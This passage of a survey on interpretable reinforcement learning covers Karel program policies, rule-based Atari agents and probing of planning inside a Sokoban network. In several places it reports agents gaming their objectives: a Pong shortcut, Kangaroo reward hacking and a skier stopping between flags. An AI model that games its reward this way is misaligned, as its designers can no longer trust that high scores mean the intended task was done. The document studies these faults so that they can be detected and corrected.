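The older tasks take fewer than 500 steps. Lin and colleagues therefore designed five tasks that take more than 3,000, called Karel-Long:

- **Seesaw:** collect 64 markers that appear alternately in two rooms joined by a corridor.
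- **Up-N-Down:** collect 100 markers that appear alternately at the top and bottom of a staircase, with a penalty for leaving the stairs.
- **Farmer:** fill the grid with markers, collect them all, and repeat, for ten rounds.
- **Inf-DoorKey:** go round four rooms, picking up a marker in one and putting it down in the next. Each success opens the next door.
- **Inf-Harvester:** clear a grid on which each marker collected has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced, which makes nearly 400 markers in all.

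The table shows average returns over five training runs, where the maximum is again 1. The fourth column gives results for a network that switches between Karel's five basic actions instead of between programs.

| Task | POMP | Neural policy | Switching single actions | HPRL | LEAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seesaw | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Up-N-Down | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
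| Farmer | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Inf-DoorKey | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Inf-Harvester | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

POMP was best on every task, and on Seesaw and Up-N-Down no other method worked at all. HPRL's low scores are less informative because Lin and colleagues kept its limit of five programs. If each program stops after 100 actions, as in the original method, HPRL can take at most 500 actions in a task that needs 3,000. The comparison with single actions is fairer, because the switching network is the same and only the modes differ. It suggests that having whole programs to choose from accounts for much of POMP's success. Choosing well matters too, since random switching between POMP's programs scored between 0.01 and 0.15.

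Lin and colleagues then made Farmer and Inf-Harvester up to 16 times longer without further training, so that POMP's longest run reached 48,000 steps. POMP's return fell much less than those of the other methods on Farmer, but on Inf-Harvester the neural policy and the single-action version also lost only a little. The evidence that POMP copes better than networks with extra length therefore comes only from Farmer.

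These tasks are long mainly because they repeat. In Seesaw, Karel crosses the same corridor dozens of times, and each marker brings an immediate reward. The grid shows where the next marker is, so an early decision rarely affects what Karel should do thousands of steps later. Karel-Long is therefore a demanding test of whether a policy can keep repeating a routine, but a much weaker test of whether an agent can prepare early for something that happens near the end.

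Lin and colleagues call POMP's policy "only partially or locally interpretable", because a reader can follow each program but not the network that chooses between them. A reader also learns little from some of the programs. The modes for Farmer, for example, are mostly long lists of moves in which Karel picks up and puts down markers, without a loop to show what the moves are for.

To explain the switching, Lin and colleagues extract a state machine from the trained network, using a method that Koul, Fern and Greydanus published in 2019. The method compresses what the network computes from each grid into a small set of codes, then tabulates which mode follows which code. The result has three modes and four codes for Inf-Harvester, and five modes and 31 codes for Farmer. A code such as "O17" stands for a pattern in the network's calculations, so a reader can learn that it leads from one mode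 to another without knowing what it looks like on the grid. In the parking example, the condition was instead a distance to the next car. POMP is therefore interpretable by design within each mode, but its switching has only a post-hoc explanation.

### Editing programs directly

LEAPS, HPRL and POMP all depend on a learned space of programs. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) tests whether that space makes the search any easier, by comparing it with a simple search over the programs themselves. The simple method is *hill climbing*:

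1. Write the program as a tree, with commands and tests as its nodes.
2. Make a number of variants, each by replacing one randomly chosen part of the tree with a new random part that obeys the grammar.
3. Run the variants. If one earns a higher return than the current program, continue from that one. Otherwise, stop.

There is no encoder to train, and the search isn't limited to programs that resemble a training set. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024; ICLR 2025) reports that this kind of search over programs had produced the best results on Karel up to then. That weakens the case for LEAPS, whose main idea was to learn the search space.

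Hill climbing stops as soon as no variant of the current program does better. If a task gives a reward only at the end, almost every small change to a bad program still gets none, and the search ends with the program it started from. LLM-GS, the method in the ICLR paper, uses a large language model to guide the search. The model was trained on a great many programs and can use a description of the task, whereas LEAPS and plain hill climbing learn about a task only from the returns of the programs they run.

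Language models can also write programs for Karel tasks in a larger language than Karel's own. One wrote a breadth-first search in Python that solved Rajabpour and colleagues' wide-corridor maze. Karel's language can't express this search because it has no variables to hold the queue.

### A small network with the same inputs

Trivedi and colleagues presented the results on large grids as evidence that programs generalise better than networks. Rajabpour and colleagues tested this claim too, and found a problem similar to the one with the claim about race cars. One of the original networks received the whole grid as input, whereas the programs could test only the neighbouring squares. Another received the results of the same tests as the programs, but had a complicated memory that was hard to train.

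Rajabpour and colleagues used a plain network with a hidden layer of 32 units. Its inputs were the results of the programs' tests and its last action. The last action matters because a staircase looks the same from one square whether Karel is going up or down. They trained 30 networks per task on small grids and tested them on 100 by 100 grids, the size also used to test LEAPS.

| Task | LEAPS, small grid | LEAPS, 100 × 100 | Simple network, small grid | Simple network, 100 × 100 |
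|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The network scored 1.00 on four of the five tasks at both sizes, and beat LEAPS on the fifth, Harvester. No policy could have scored 1.00 on the large Harvester grid, because the 10,000-step limit leaves time to collect only about half of the markers. An episode in the large maze could last up to 100,000 steps. A policy that sees only the neighbouring squares can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of this kind of any size. It also has fewer accidental patterns to learn.

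This explains the results on large grids better than the difference between programs and networks does, but it may not explain those on Karel-Long, where the neural policy saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues did not try their simple network on those tasks. Access to the last action is evidently not enough, because the version of POMP that switches between single actions receives both the last action and the whole grid but failed on Seesaw and Up-N-Down.

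The simple network is also easier to read than it first appears. Its inputs amount to four yes-or-no answers and the previous action, which is one of five or none at the start, so there are at most 16 × 6 = 96 different situations. Running the trained network on all of them would give its complete policy as a table of at most 96 rows. The table would reproduce the network exactly and be shorter than the decision tree that VIPER extracted for Pong.

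## Atari games: rules over objects and rules over skills

A Karel program can test whether the next square is clear because the simulator provides that test, but an Atari game provides only a picture. Neural policies usually receive the last four frames in greyscale, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. None of these numbers stands for an enemy or a ladder, so something has to turn the pixels into objects before anyone can write a rule such as "if an enemy is close, jump".

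Earlier methods used readable rules about objects to choose every joystick movement. In some later methods, the rules choose between skills, such as "surface" or "fight", and neural networks control the joystick. Most of these methods come from overlapping teams at the Technical University of Darmstadt, so few of the results have been independently confirmed.

### Turning pixels into objects

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) supplies many of these methods with object-centric states, which give the category, position, size and colour of every object in a frame. One of the two ways it can find objects is to filter the picture by colour and apply human knowledge of the game. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle has the same colour as the score, but only the paddle appears between the white boundary lines.

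The other way is to read the console's memory, which holds only 128 bytes. To decode it, the researchers tracked objects by colour during play and looked for bytes that changed in step with an object's position. They also altered single bytes to see what changed on the screen. Reading the memory is about 50 times faster than filtering colours, and it keeps track of objects that blink or overlap. On seven games, the memory method scored 94 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections, with the colour method as the reference. Two neural networks that learn to find objects without labels scored 77 and 32.

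A robot can't look up the position of a cup this way, so the method avoids the perception problem instead of solving it. It lets researchers study the rules separately from vision.

Someone also has to decide what counts as an object. Delfosse and colleagues count only small things the player can interact with, and treat walls as background. This does little harm in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man the agent gets the positions of the ghosts and no description of the maze.

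Rules need relations as well as objects, and the meaning of a relation can depend on the game. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives "left of" as an example. In the platform game Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only if the player is on the same platform. In the submarine game Seaquest, a player can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the player's position is judged relative to the midpoint between two flags. Connecting a symbol such as "left of" to the right situations is called *symbol grounding*. In most of these methods, a person does this by writing a separate function for each relation in each game.

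### NUDGE: weighted logic rules

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduced NUDGE, which learns a policy as a set of weighted rules. One example rule, from a game with a key, is to go right if the agent doesn't have the key and the key is to its right.

NUDGE attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to every fact. Suppose the confidence is 0.8 that the first object is the agent, 0.6 that the second is an enemy, and 0.3 that the two are close together. NUDGE multiplies the confidences of a rule's conditions, so the rule "jump if an enemy is close" has a strength of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144 before weighting. If several rules support the same action, NUDGE combines their strengths using a smooth version of the maximum. It then converts the totals for all the actions into probabilities. Because every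 step is smooth, gradient training can adjust the weights.

The rules themselves come from a search that a trained neural policy guides:

1. Start with very simple rules for each action, and make new ones by adding a condition.
2. Treat each new rule as a complete policy, and measure how closely its action probabilities match the neural policy's over many states.
3. Keep the best rules and extend them again.
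4. Give the selected rules random weights, and train the weights by reinforcement learning with a neural critic.

The neural policy makes the search for rules manageable. In earlier methods, which filled in rule templates, the number of candidate rules grew exponentially with the number of objects and relations.

Delfosse and colleagues report that NUDGE outperformed purely neural agents on two Atari games and three games of their own. But its policies can be long. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) prints a NUDGE policy for Seaquest with 16 rules and 46 conditions. Some rules are clear, such as "if oxygen is low, go up". Two others have identical conditions (a visible enemy, close by and at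 the same depth), but one supports going up and the other going down. A reader would need the rules' weights to know which one counts more.

### SCoBots and the Pong shortcut

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a chain of readable steps instead. Their agents are called SCoBots, short for "successive concept bottleneck agents", and choose an action in three stages:

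1. List the objects, with their present and previous positions and other properties.
2. Calculate relations between them, such as distance and speed, using functions that a person has chosen.
3. Pass the results through a decision tree, which picks the action.

The first two stages are *bottlenecks* because the tree receives only the objects and relations. The researchers train a small neural network on the same inputs, then use VIPER to distil it into the tree. A person can step in at any stage by deleting objects, relations or actions, or by using the relations to define extra rewards.

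The second stage matters more for a tree than for a network. A network can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but a tree that tests one number at a time needs many tests just to approximate it. Removing the relations made the trees perform worse in six of nine games and the networks in only one.

SCoBots scored roughly as well as networks trained on pixels with the same 20 million frames. In Pong, where each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball, they won by an average of 17.2 points out of a possible 21. But when the researchers traced a decision through the tree, they found that the agent was largely ignoring the ball and relying on the vertical distance between the two paddles.

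In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so its height is almost as informative as the ball's. In 100,000 frames of random play, the two heights had a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

To check this explanation, the researchers tested the trained agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent was invisible but still played. Both the SCoBots and the networks trained on pixels dropped to the level of random play, which suggests that the networks had learned the same shortcut. Saliency maps had not revealed the shortcut. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that was playing properly.

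To correct this, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. The new SCoBot won by an average of 17.5 points, so it played the ordinary game no worse than before, and it could also play when the opponent was invisible. It had learned to hit steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach.

This is one of the best examples of a readable policy exposing a fault that nobody had suspected. An engineer could also hide the opponent from a pixel network, but would first need a reason to do so. Here, reading the tree raised the suspicion and the experiment confirmed it. A tree alone may not make such a shortcut obvious, though. Emunds and colleagues print a SCoBots tree for Pong with 31 tests, of which 26 involve the ball and only five the opponent (two involve both). This may not be the tree that revealed the shortcut, but nobody could tell from the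 names alone how much it depends on the opponent. Some of its tests subtract the ball's horizontal position from the paddle's height, which has no obvious meaning, and at least four lead to the same action whatever the result.

### Correcting the reward

Kangaroo has a different fault. According to the game's documentation, the mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tend to stay there and punch. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended.

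Delfosse and colleagues fixed it with an extra reward for moving towards the joey, which meant going left on some platforms, right on others, and upwards. The guided SCoBots completed the level every time, while the unguided ones and the pixel networks did not. But the new reward in effect describes the route through one level, so whoever wrote it did much of the planning.

An extra reward can easily go wrong, as it did in Skiing. The game deducts points as time passes but gives the reward for passing between flags only at the end of the run, so an agent can't easily tell which turns earned it. The researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. When they also added a reward for speed, the score rose from about −23,000 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player.

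In Pong, a random agent needs about 2,230 steps on average to win a point, so even the first reward can take a long time to arrive. An extra reward for staying level with the ball reduced this to about 820 steps, and agents trained with it did not rely on the opponent. Readable concepts make such rewards easy to write, but a neural policy could also learn from those rewards.

### Editable programs and long formulas

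SCoBots rely on a person to choose the relations. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) automates part of that choice. Its method, INTERPRETER, distils a neural policy into a tree whose tests can use either a single feature or the difference between two, so one test can use the player's height minus the ball's height. The method converts the tree to Python and merges redundant branches, and an expert can then edit the code.

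The number of possible differences grows quickly with the number of features. Seaquest has 172 features and therefore 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER first removes features that never change, such as the position of a fixed ladder, which leaves 54 features and 1,431 pairs in Seaquest. Without this step, the computer ran out of memory on some games.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their neural teachers in six of eight Atari games. In Pong, 16 nodes were enough, far fewer than in VIPER's tree, though VIPER used a different teacher. In Tennis, no program of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher. Kohler and colleagues also tested the resampling step that had made VIPER's trees so much smaller than DAgger's. It had no effect on average in their version of Pong. They suggest this may be because their trees use differences, or because they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth.

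INSIGHT, a 2024 method by Luo and colleagues, represents a policy as polynomial formulas and uses a language model to explain them. Kohler and colleagues doubt these explanations, because the language model may describe its prior knowledge of how to play the game instead of the formulas. The formulas do need explanation. In a set that Emunds and colleagues print for Pong, the score for one downward action has more than 20 terms. The largest coefficient for the ball in that formula is 0.15, while one of the opponent's past positions has a coefficient of −2.8. If the inputs are on similar scales, this policy probably depends on the opponent's paddle as well as the ball.

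### BlendRL and GRAIL: mixed policies and learned concepts

Hand-written relations can't easily describe fine movements, such as dodging a missile. BlendRL (2025) therefore combines a logic policy like NUDGE's with a neural policy that works from pixels. A blending module weights the two policies according to the situation. The agent is more flexible, but a person can no longer read the whole policy.

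Shindo and colleagues built GRAIL on top of BlendRL so that the agent could learn its own relations. A language model first writes a general definition of a concept such as "left of". A trainable function then replaces the hand-written function for that concept. The training algorithm adjusts the new function to earn more reward, but penalizes it for departing from the language model's definition. If the penalty is too strong, the concept can't adapt to the game, and if it is too weak, the concept may lose its meaning.

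GRAIL learned concepts that suited each game. In Kangaroo, "left of ladder" was active in horizontal bands along the platforms. In Skiing, the equivalent concept covered diagonal areas above the flags, because a skier has to start turning early. GRAIL matched or outperformed agents with hand-written concepts in simplified versions of the games. In the full games, there was a trade-off between earning reward and achieving the intended goal.

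Learned grounding saves work but makes rules harder to interpret. A rule that contains "left of flag" looks the same whether the concept means "to the left" or "in the area where turning increases reward". The reader has to inspect the learned function as well as the rule to know which meaning applies.

### Rules as a training aid: from SDRL to H2RL

Even with good concepts, a policy needs many rules if it chooses every joystick movement, but it can be shorter if it chooses between skills instead. SDRL, which Lyu, Yang and colleagues published in 2019, is an early example. A symbolic planner works out a sequence of subtasks, and neural policies learn to carry them out. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an explorer has to cross a dangerous room and fetch a key to open a door. An agent that acts at random rarely earns any reward in this game. A plan supplies intermediate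 goals, such as reaching a particular ladder, though somebody has to describe them first.

Ye, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options*, use rules and skills only to get training started. In their method, H2RL, experts define the skills, and the researchers train each one in a modified version of the game. To teach climbing in Kangaroo, for example, they take away the coconuts and give a reward of 20 for reaching certain positions. Logic rules then choose between the skills. In Donkey Kong, where the player climbs past rolling barrels, there are only three rules:

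- If nothing is nearby, climb.
- If there is a hammer on the level, use the hammer.
- If a barrel is close, jump over it.

Meanwhile, a new neural network learns to play from pixels and shares control with the rules:

action probabilities = β × (rules and skills) + (1 − β) × (network)

If the rules and skills give moving up a probability of 0.9, the network gives it 0.1, and β is 0.75, the agent moves up with probability 0.70. A gating module changes β to suit the situation. After this stage, the researchers drop the rules and skills and continue training the network alone on the game's ordinary reward.

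In Kangaroo, three standard neural agents never reached the second floor. The rules and skills alone always reached the second floor and got to the fourth in 30 per cent of runs. Two of the three kinds of network that H2RL pretrained reached the fourth floor every time, and the third, which still shared control with the rules, did so half of the time. A network that received the object list but no rules never reached the third floor, so the benefit did not come just from better inputs.

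After the second stage of training, H2RL's network scored 131,842 in Kangaroo and 216,793 in Donkey Kong, compared with 14,592 and 4,536 for an ordinary network. The rules and skills alone earned about 900 points in Donkey Kong, so the network far outperformed the system it had learned from. However, Ye and colleagues report which floors the agent reached only for the earlier stage. We can only infer from the final agent's score that it still climbs towards the joey in Kangaroo, and this inference is risky because the game is known for reward hacking.

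H2RL is good evidence that readable rules can help an agent overcome a misleading reward, but the finished policy is an ordinary neural network that people can't read.

### NEXUS: four rules for Seaquest

NEXUS, the method of Emunds and colleagues, keeps the rules in control after training. Each skill is a neural network with its own reward, and a top layer chooses a skill at every step. The researchers compared three kinds of top layer:

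- **Neural:** a network estimates the return from each skill and picks the highest.
- **Symbolic:** a short program picks the skill.
- **Mixed:** a program decides which skills are allowed, and a network picks between them.

The symbolic top layer for Seaquest is short enough to give in full:

1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has collected all the divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
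3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue divers.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The skills learn together from the same experience. While "fight" controls the agent, the network for "surface" also learns from the resulting experience, because Q-learning can use actions that another policy chose.

In July 2025, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, the game's manual and a description of the state, and had it generate the skills, rewards and rules. The overall structure of its output was useful, but people had to revise the details, though newer models might need less correction. For example, its Seaquest code calculated how many divers the submarine had collected by subtracting the number visible from six. When no divers were visible, it would have counted a full load and sent the submarine to the surface. In Kangaroo, its climbing reward counted every upward movement without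 penalizing downward ones, so an agent could have earned it by hopping on the spot. The researchers corrected both errors, set distance thresholds and changed the order of some rules. For Crafter, a survival game that combines elements of Minecraft and NetHack, they wrote all the skill rewards themselves.

The table shows average results for Seaquest and Kangaroo. The "no threats" columns show results on easier versions of the games that have no enemies or projectiles and that the agents had not seen in training. PPO and PQN are standard neural methods, trained here on the same kind of object lists. Level completion can exceed 100 per cent, presumably because some agents continue into the next level.

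| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers | Divers, no threats | Kangaroo score | Level completion | Level completion, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 550 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 950 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 1,889 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 1,030 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 909 | 86% | 72% |
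| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1,522 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 1,956 | 102% | 118% |

All three versions of NEXUS collected more divers and climbed further than PPO and PQN. The Kangaroo columns also show why score is a poor measure of success, since the version with a neural top layer scored almost twice as much as the one with a symbolic top layer but completed less of the level.

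Removing the enemies from Seaquest makes the game easier for a person, yet PPO, PQN and NEXUS with a neural top layer all scored zero points, although they picked up a few divers. The symbolic version of NEXUS collected more than three times as many divers as it did with enemies present. A reader could have predicted this change from the program, because without enemies rule 2 never applies and the submarine goes after divers whenever one is available. In Kangaroo, however, the symbolic version did worse without threats.

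The older methods outperformed NEXUS on some measures. BlendRL collected more divers in both versions of Seaquest, and both BlendRL and NUDGE got further in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute the strong results in versions without threats to extensive hand-written logic. NUDGE did very poorly in Seaquest, scoring 47 points, fewer than the 68 that Delfosse and colleagues list for random play. Scores vary so widely between papers that small differences between these methods mean little. BlendRL earned 2,139 points in Seaquest here but only 117 in the experiments by Ye and colleagues.

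In Crafter, the language model proposed five skills: gathering resources, making tools, meeting bodily needs, fighting and exploring. NEXUS learned all five, while PQN concentrated on some of them. When the researchers removed the need to drink, every version of NEXUS did at least as well as before.

The separate skills seem important to these results. In Seaquest and Kangaroo, the researchers trained a single network on the same skill rewards, combined in three ways. It learned some individual behaviours but did not coordinate them, and it performed far worse than NEXUS.

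### Visible goals, hidden movements

NEXUS's symbolic policy for Seaquest is much easier to read than NUDGE's. It has four rules and four conditions, compared with 16 and 46. Emunds and colleagues calculate that a decision takes an average of three checks with NEXUS and 23.6 with NUDGE. These figures exclude NEXUS's neural skills, which handle behavior that many of NUDGE's rules describe. For example, NUDGE has rules for when to turn, aim and fire, while the NEXUS program contains only the instruction to fight and leaves those decisions to a neural skill.

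A reader of the symbolic version therefore knows which goal the agent is pursuing and why. If the submarine surfaces too late, an engineer can raise the oxygen threshold. The skill's reward also shows what its designers wanted it to learn. But the reader still can't tell how the submarine will move, or whether the skill has found a shortcut, as the skier did by stopping between the flags. POMP, the Karel method, does the reverse, using readable programs as skills and a neural network to switch between them.

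The mixed version also hides part of the choice of goal, because the network determines which of the permitted skills the agent uses. In Seaquest, the rules allow the agent to surface when oxygen is low but don't require it to. The agent used the surfacing skill in only 70 per cent of the steps in which the rules allowed it.

Both versions also depend on reliable object detection. When the researchers made the detector miss 10 per cent of objects and added small errors to the measurements, all the agents did much worse in Seaquest unless they had trained with the same errors.

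The rules are short partly because these games display the information the agent needs. Seaquest shows the remaining oxygen and the number of divers on board, so the program can choose a goal from the current state without a record of earlier states. It also doesn't need a plan, since each rule responds to an immediate need. A longer game may require an agent to remember a place it left thousands of steps ago or to finish a job after an interruption. The program then has to keep track of its goals, as the Craftax program does.

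## Sokoban: finding a plan inside a trained network

Instead of using a readable policy, researchers can keep the neural network, which is often the stronger player, and explain it after training. These post-hoc explanations may be wrong, so it is important to test them well. Earlier researchers relied heavily on saliency maps and seldom tested their interpretations of them. In two studies of networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, researchers tested their explanations by changing the network's internal activity and watching what the agent did.

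### Saliency maps and untested stories

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known claim is that trained agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. Saliency maps seem to support this claim, because they highlight the tunnel. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested it by shifting the whole pattern of bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlight should have followed the tunnel at about the same strength. Instead, the highlight faded when the tunnel moved left and grew brighter when the tunnel moved right.

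They also studied Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's character. They changed the displayed score in four ways, for example by replacing it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, but the score's brightness hardly changed, so it did not indicate how much the agent depended on the score. The researchers also found almost no relationship between an enemy's brightness and its distance from the player, although nearby enemies had seemed brighter. They tested this first by measuring both and then by moving the enemies.

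Such checks were rare. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that were based on saliency maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. One claim was that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, which seems hard to refute with any observation.

These experiments show that a plausible explanation can fail a simple test, but they used one kind of agent in two games, so they don't show that most published explanations are false. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the game itself. Blurring a few pixels is a poor substitute because it produces images that the game would never show.

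### Why Sokoban needs a plan

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One careless push can make the level impossible, even if this only becomes clear much later. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every level quickly.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) designed levels that show the difficulty. One box is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point immediately but blocks the corridor, so the player can't reach the second box. The player has to push the first box out of the way instead.

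The agent is *model-free*, meaning it has no built-in simulator of the game or search procedure for trying out moves in advance. Its network, of a type called DRC, has three layers. Each layer has a memory of 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board. Before each action, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3 per cent of ordinary levels it had not seen before.

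The agent solved none of the 200 corridor levels at its normal pace. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first few steps, giving the network longer to run before it moved, it solved the vast majority. This looks like planning, but behaviour alone can't show that the agent plans, so the researchers looked for a plan inside the network.

### Reading arrows from the network's memory

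The researchers first had to guess what form a plan would take. They guessed that the network marks each square with the direction in which the agent will next move onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each mark is up, down, left or right, or "never" if the move or push won't happen.

To test this, the researchers trained *linear probes*. A probe takes the 32 numbers that a layer stores for one square and computes five weighted sums of them, one for each possible answer. The answer with the highest sum is the probe's prediction. A probe has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it can do little computation of its own. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes, using what the agent went on to do as the correct answers, and tested them on another 1,000.

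The F1 score measures a probe's accuracy, and is 1 only if the probe finds every push in a given direction and reports no false ones. Probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for box pushes in the four directions. A baseline probe given only the contents of the square scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth, but this baseline is weak because one square contains very little information. With a 3 by 3 patch of squares, the baseline scored about 0.41 and the probe on the network's memory about 0.93. Probes for the agent's own movements were less accurate, scoring about 0.8 in the third layer.

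When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, often within the first few steps of an episode. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a list of its next ten moves. The probes for this list had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes, yet they did only slightly better than probes that read the board directly. The network therefore seems to store its plan by square rather than as a sequence of moves.

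The map changes from tick to tick. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target, but this would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that avoided the problem. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the arrows became steadily better at predicting what it later did.

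### Changing the plan

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The arrows might be a by-product of some other calculation that really chooses the moves. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues wrote new arrows into the memory and watched what the agent did. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square and w is the probe's list of weights for "right", they replaced g with

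g + w

This raises the probe's score for "right" by the sum of the squared weights.

The researchers designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting them gave 200 levels of each kind. The agent normally takes the short route. They wrote "never" on the squares of the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random lists of numbers of similar size.

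| Layer changed | Agent's walk, probe weights | Agent's walk, random numbers | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked far better than random numbers in most cases. Results with random numbers varied widely, but they still worked surprisingly often. This success may be because almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it, which leaves only the long one. The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing, because random numbers almost never worked there.

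The researchers could also improve the agent's play by writing in a suitable arrow, which let it solve corridor levels that it otherwise solved only with extra time. A saliency map doesn't allow a comparable test, because it marks places on the screen but doesn't show a plan that someone could rewrite.

### How the network extends and prunes a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how another DRC network builds these routes. The network has three layers of 32 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 carry the plan. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that the network plans to push a box right from there. Anyone who knows what each channel stands for can read the plan without a probe.

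To check the labels, the researchers wiped the plan channels' memory of the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The researchers also edited channels to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent using a probe. Editing the channels that track the agent's path worked 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent using a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that only happen to vary with the plan.

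The calculation that builds a route has four parts:

1. **Start.** The network recognises boxes and targets and raises the values of plan channels on the squares beside them.
2. **Extend.** Small grids of weights, called kernels, copy a high value to the next square along. Some work forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
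3. **Prune.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels pass these back along the route and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
4. **Choose.** If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning step by turning negative values positive when part of a plan was about to fade. This preserved it 85.1 per cent of the time in channels for moves more than about ten steps away, but only 48.9 per cent of the time in channels for nearer moves, perhaps because negative values there also have other uses.

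The researchers also found that the network takes whichever route connects first, rather than comparing lengths, even though its training reward included a small penalty for every step. The first route to connect is usually the shorter one, because routes grow square by square. But when they planted two half-built routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one. This does little harm in Sokoban, but scores on ordinary levels would not reveal this kind of gap between reward and learned goal.

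The researchers could also explain one of the network's failures and partly repair it. The network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the walls. On much larger boards, its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares because the kernels were only strong enough for short routes. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let the network solve one kind of level at up to 40 by 40 squares without retraining. Larger increases could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

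### What the account leaves out

These studies give a causal account of parts of a network, which is much more than a saliency map provides. But nobody could use that account to work out the network's actions by hand, so by that test the policy is still not interpretable. Twenty-one of the 96 channels have no label, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the agent leaves one box to work on another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

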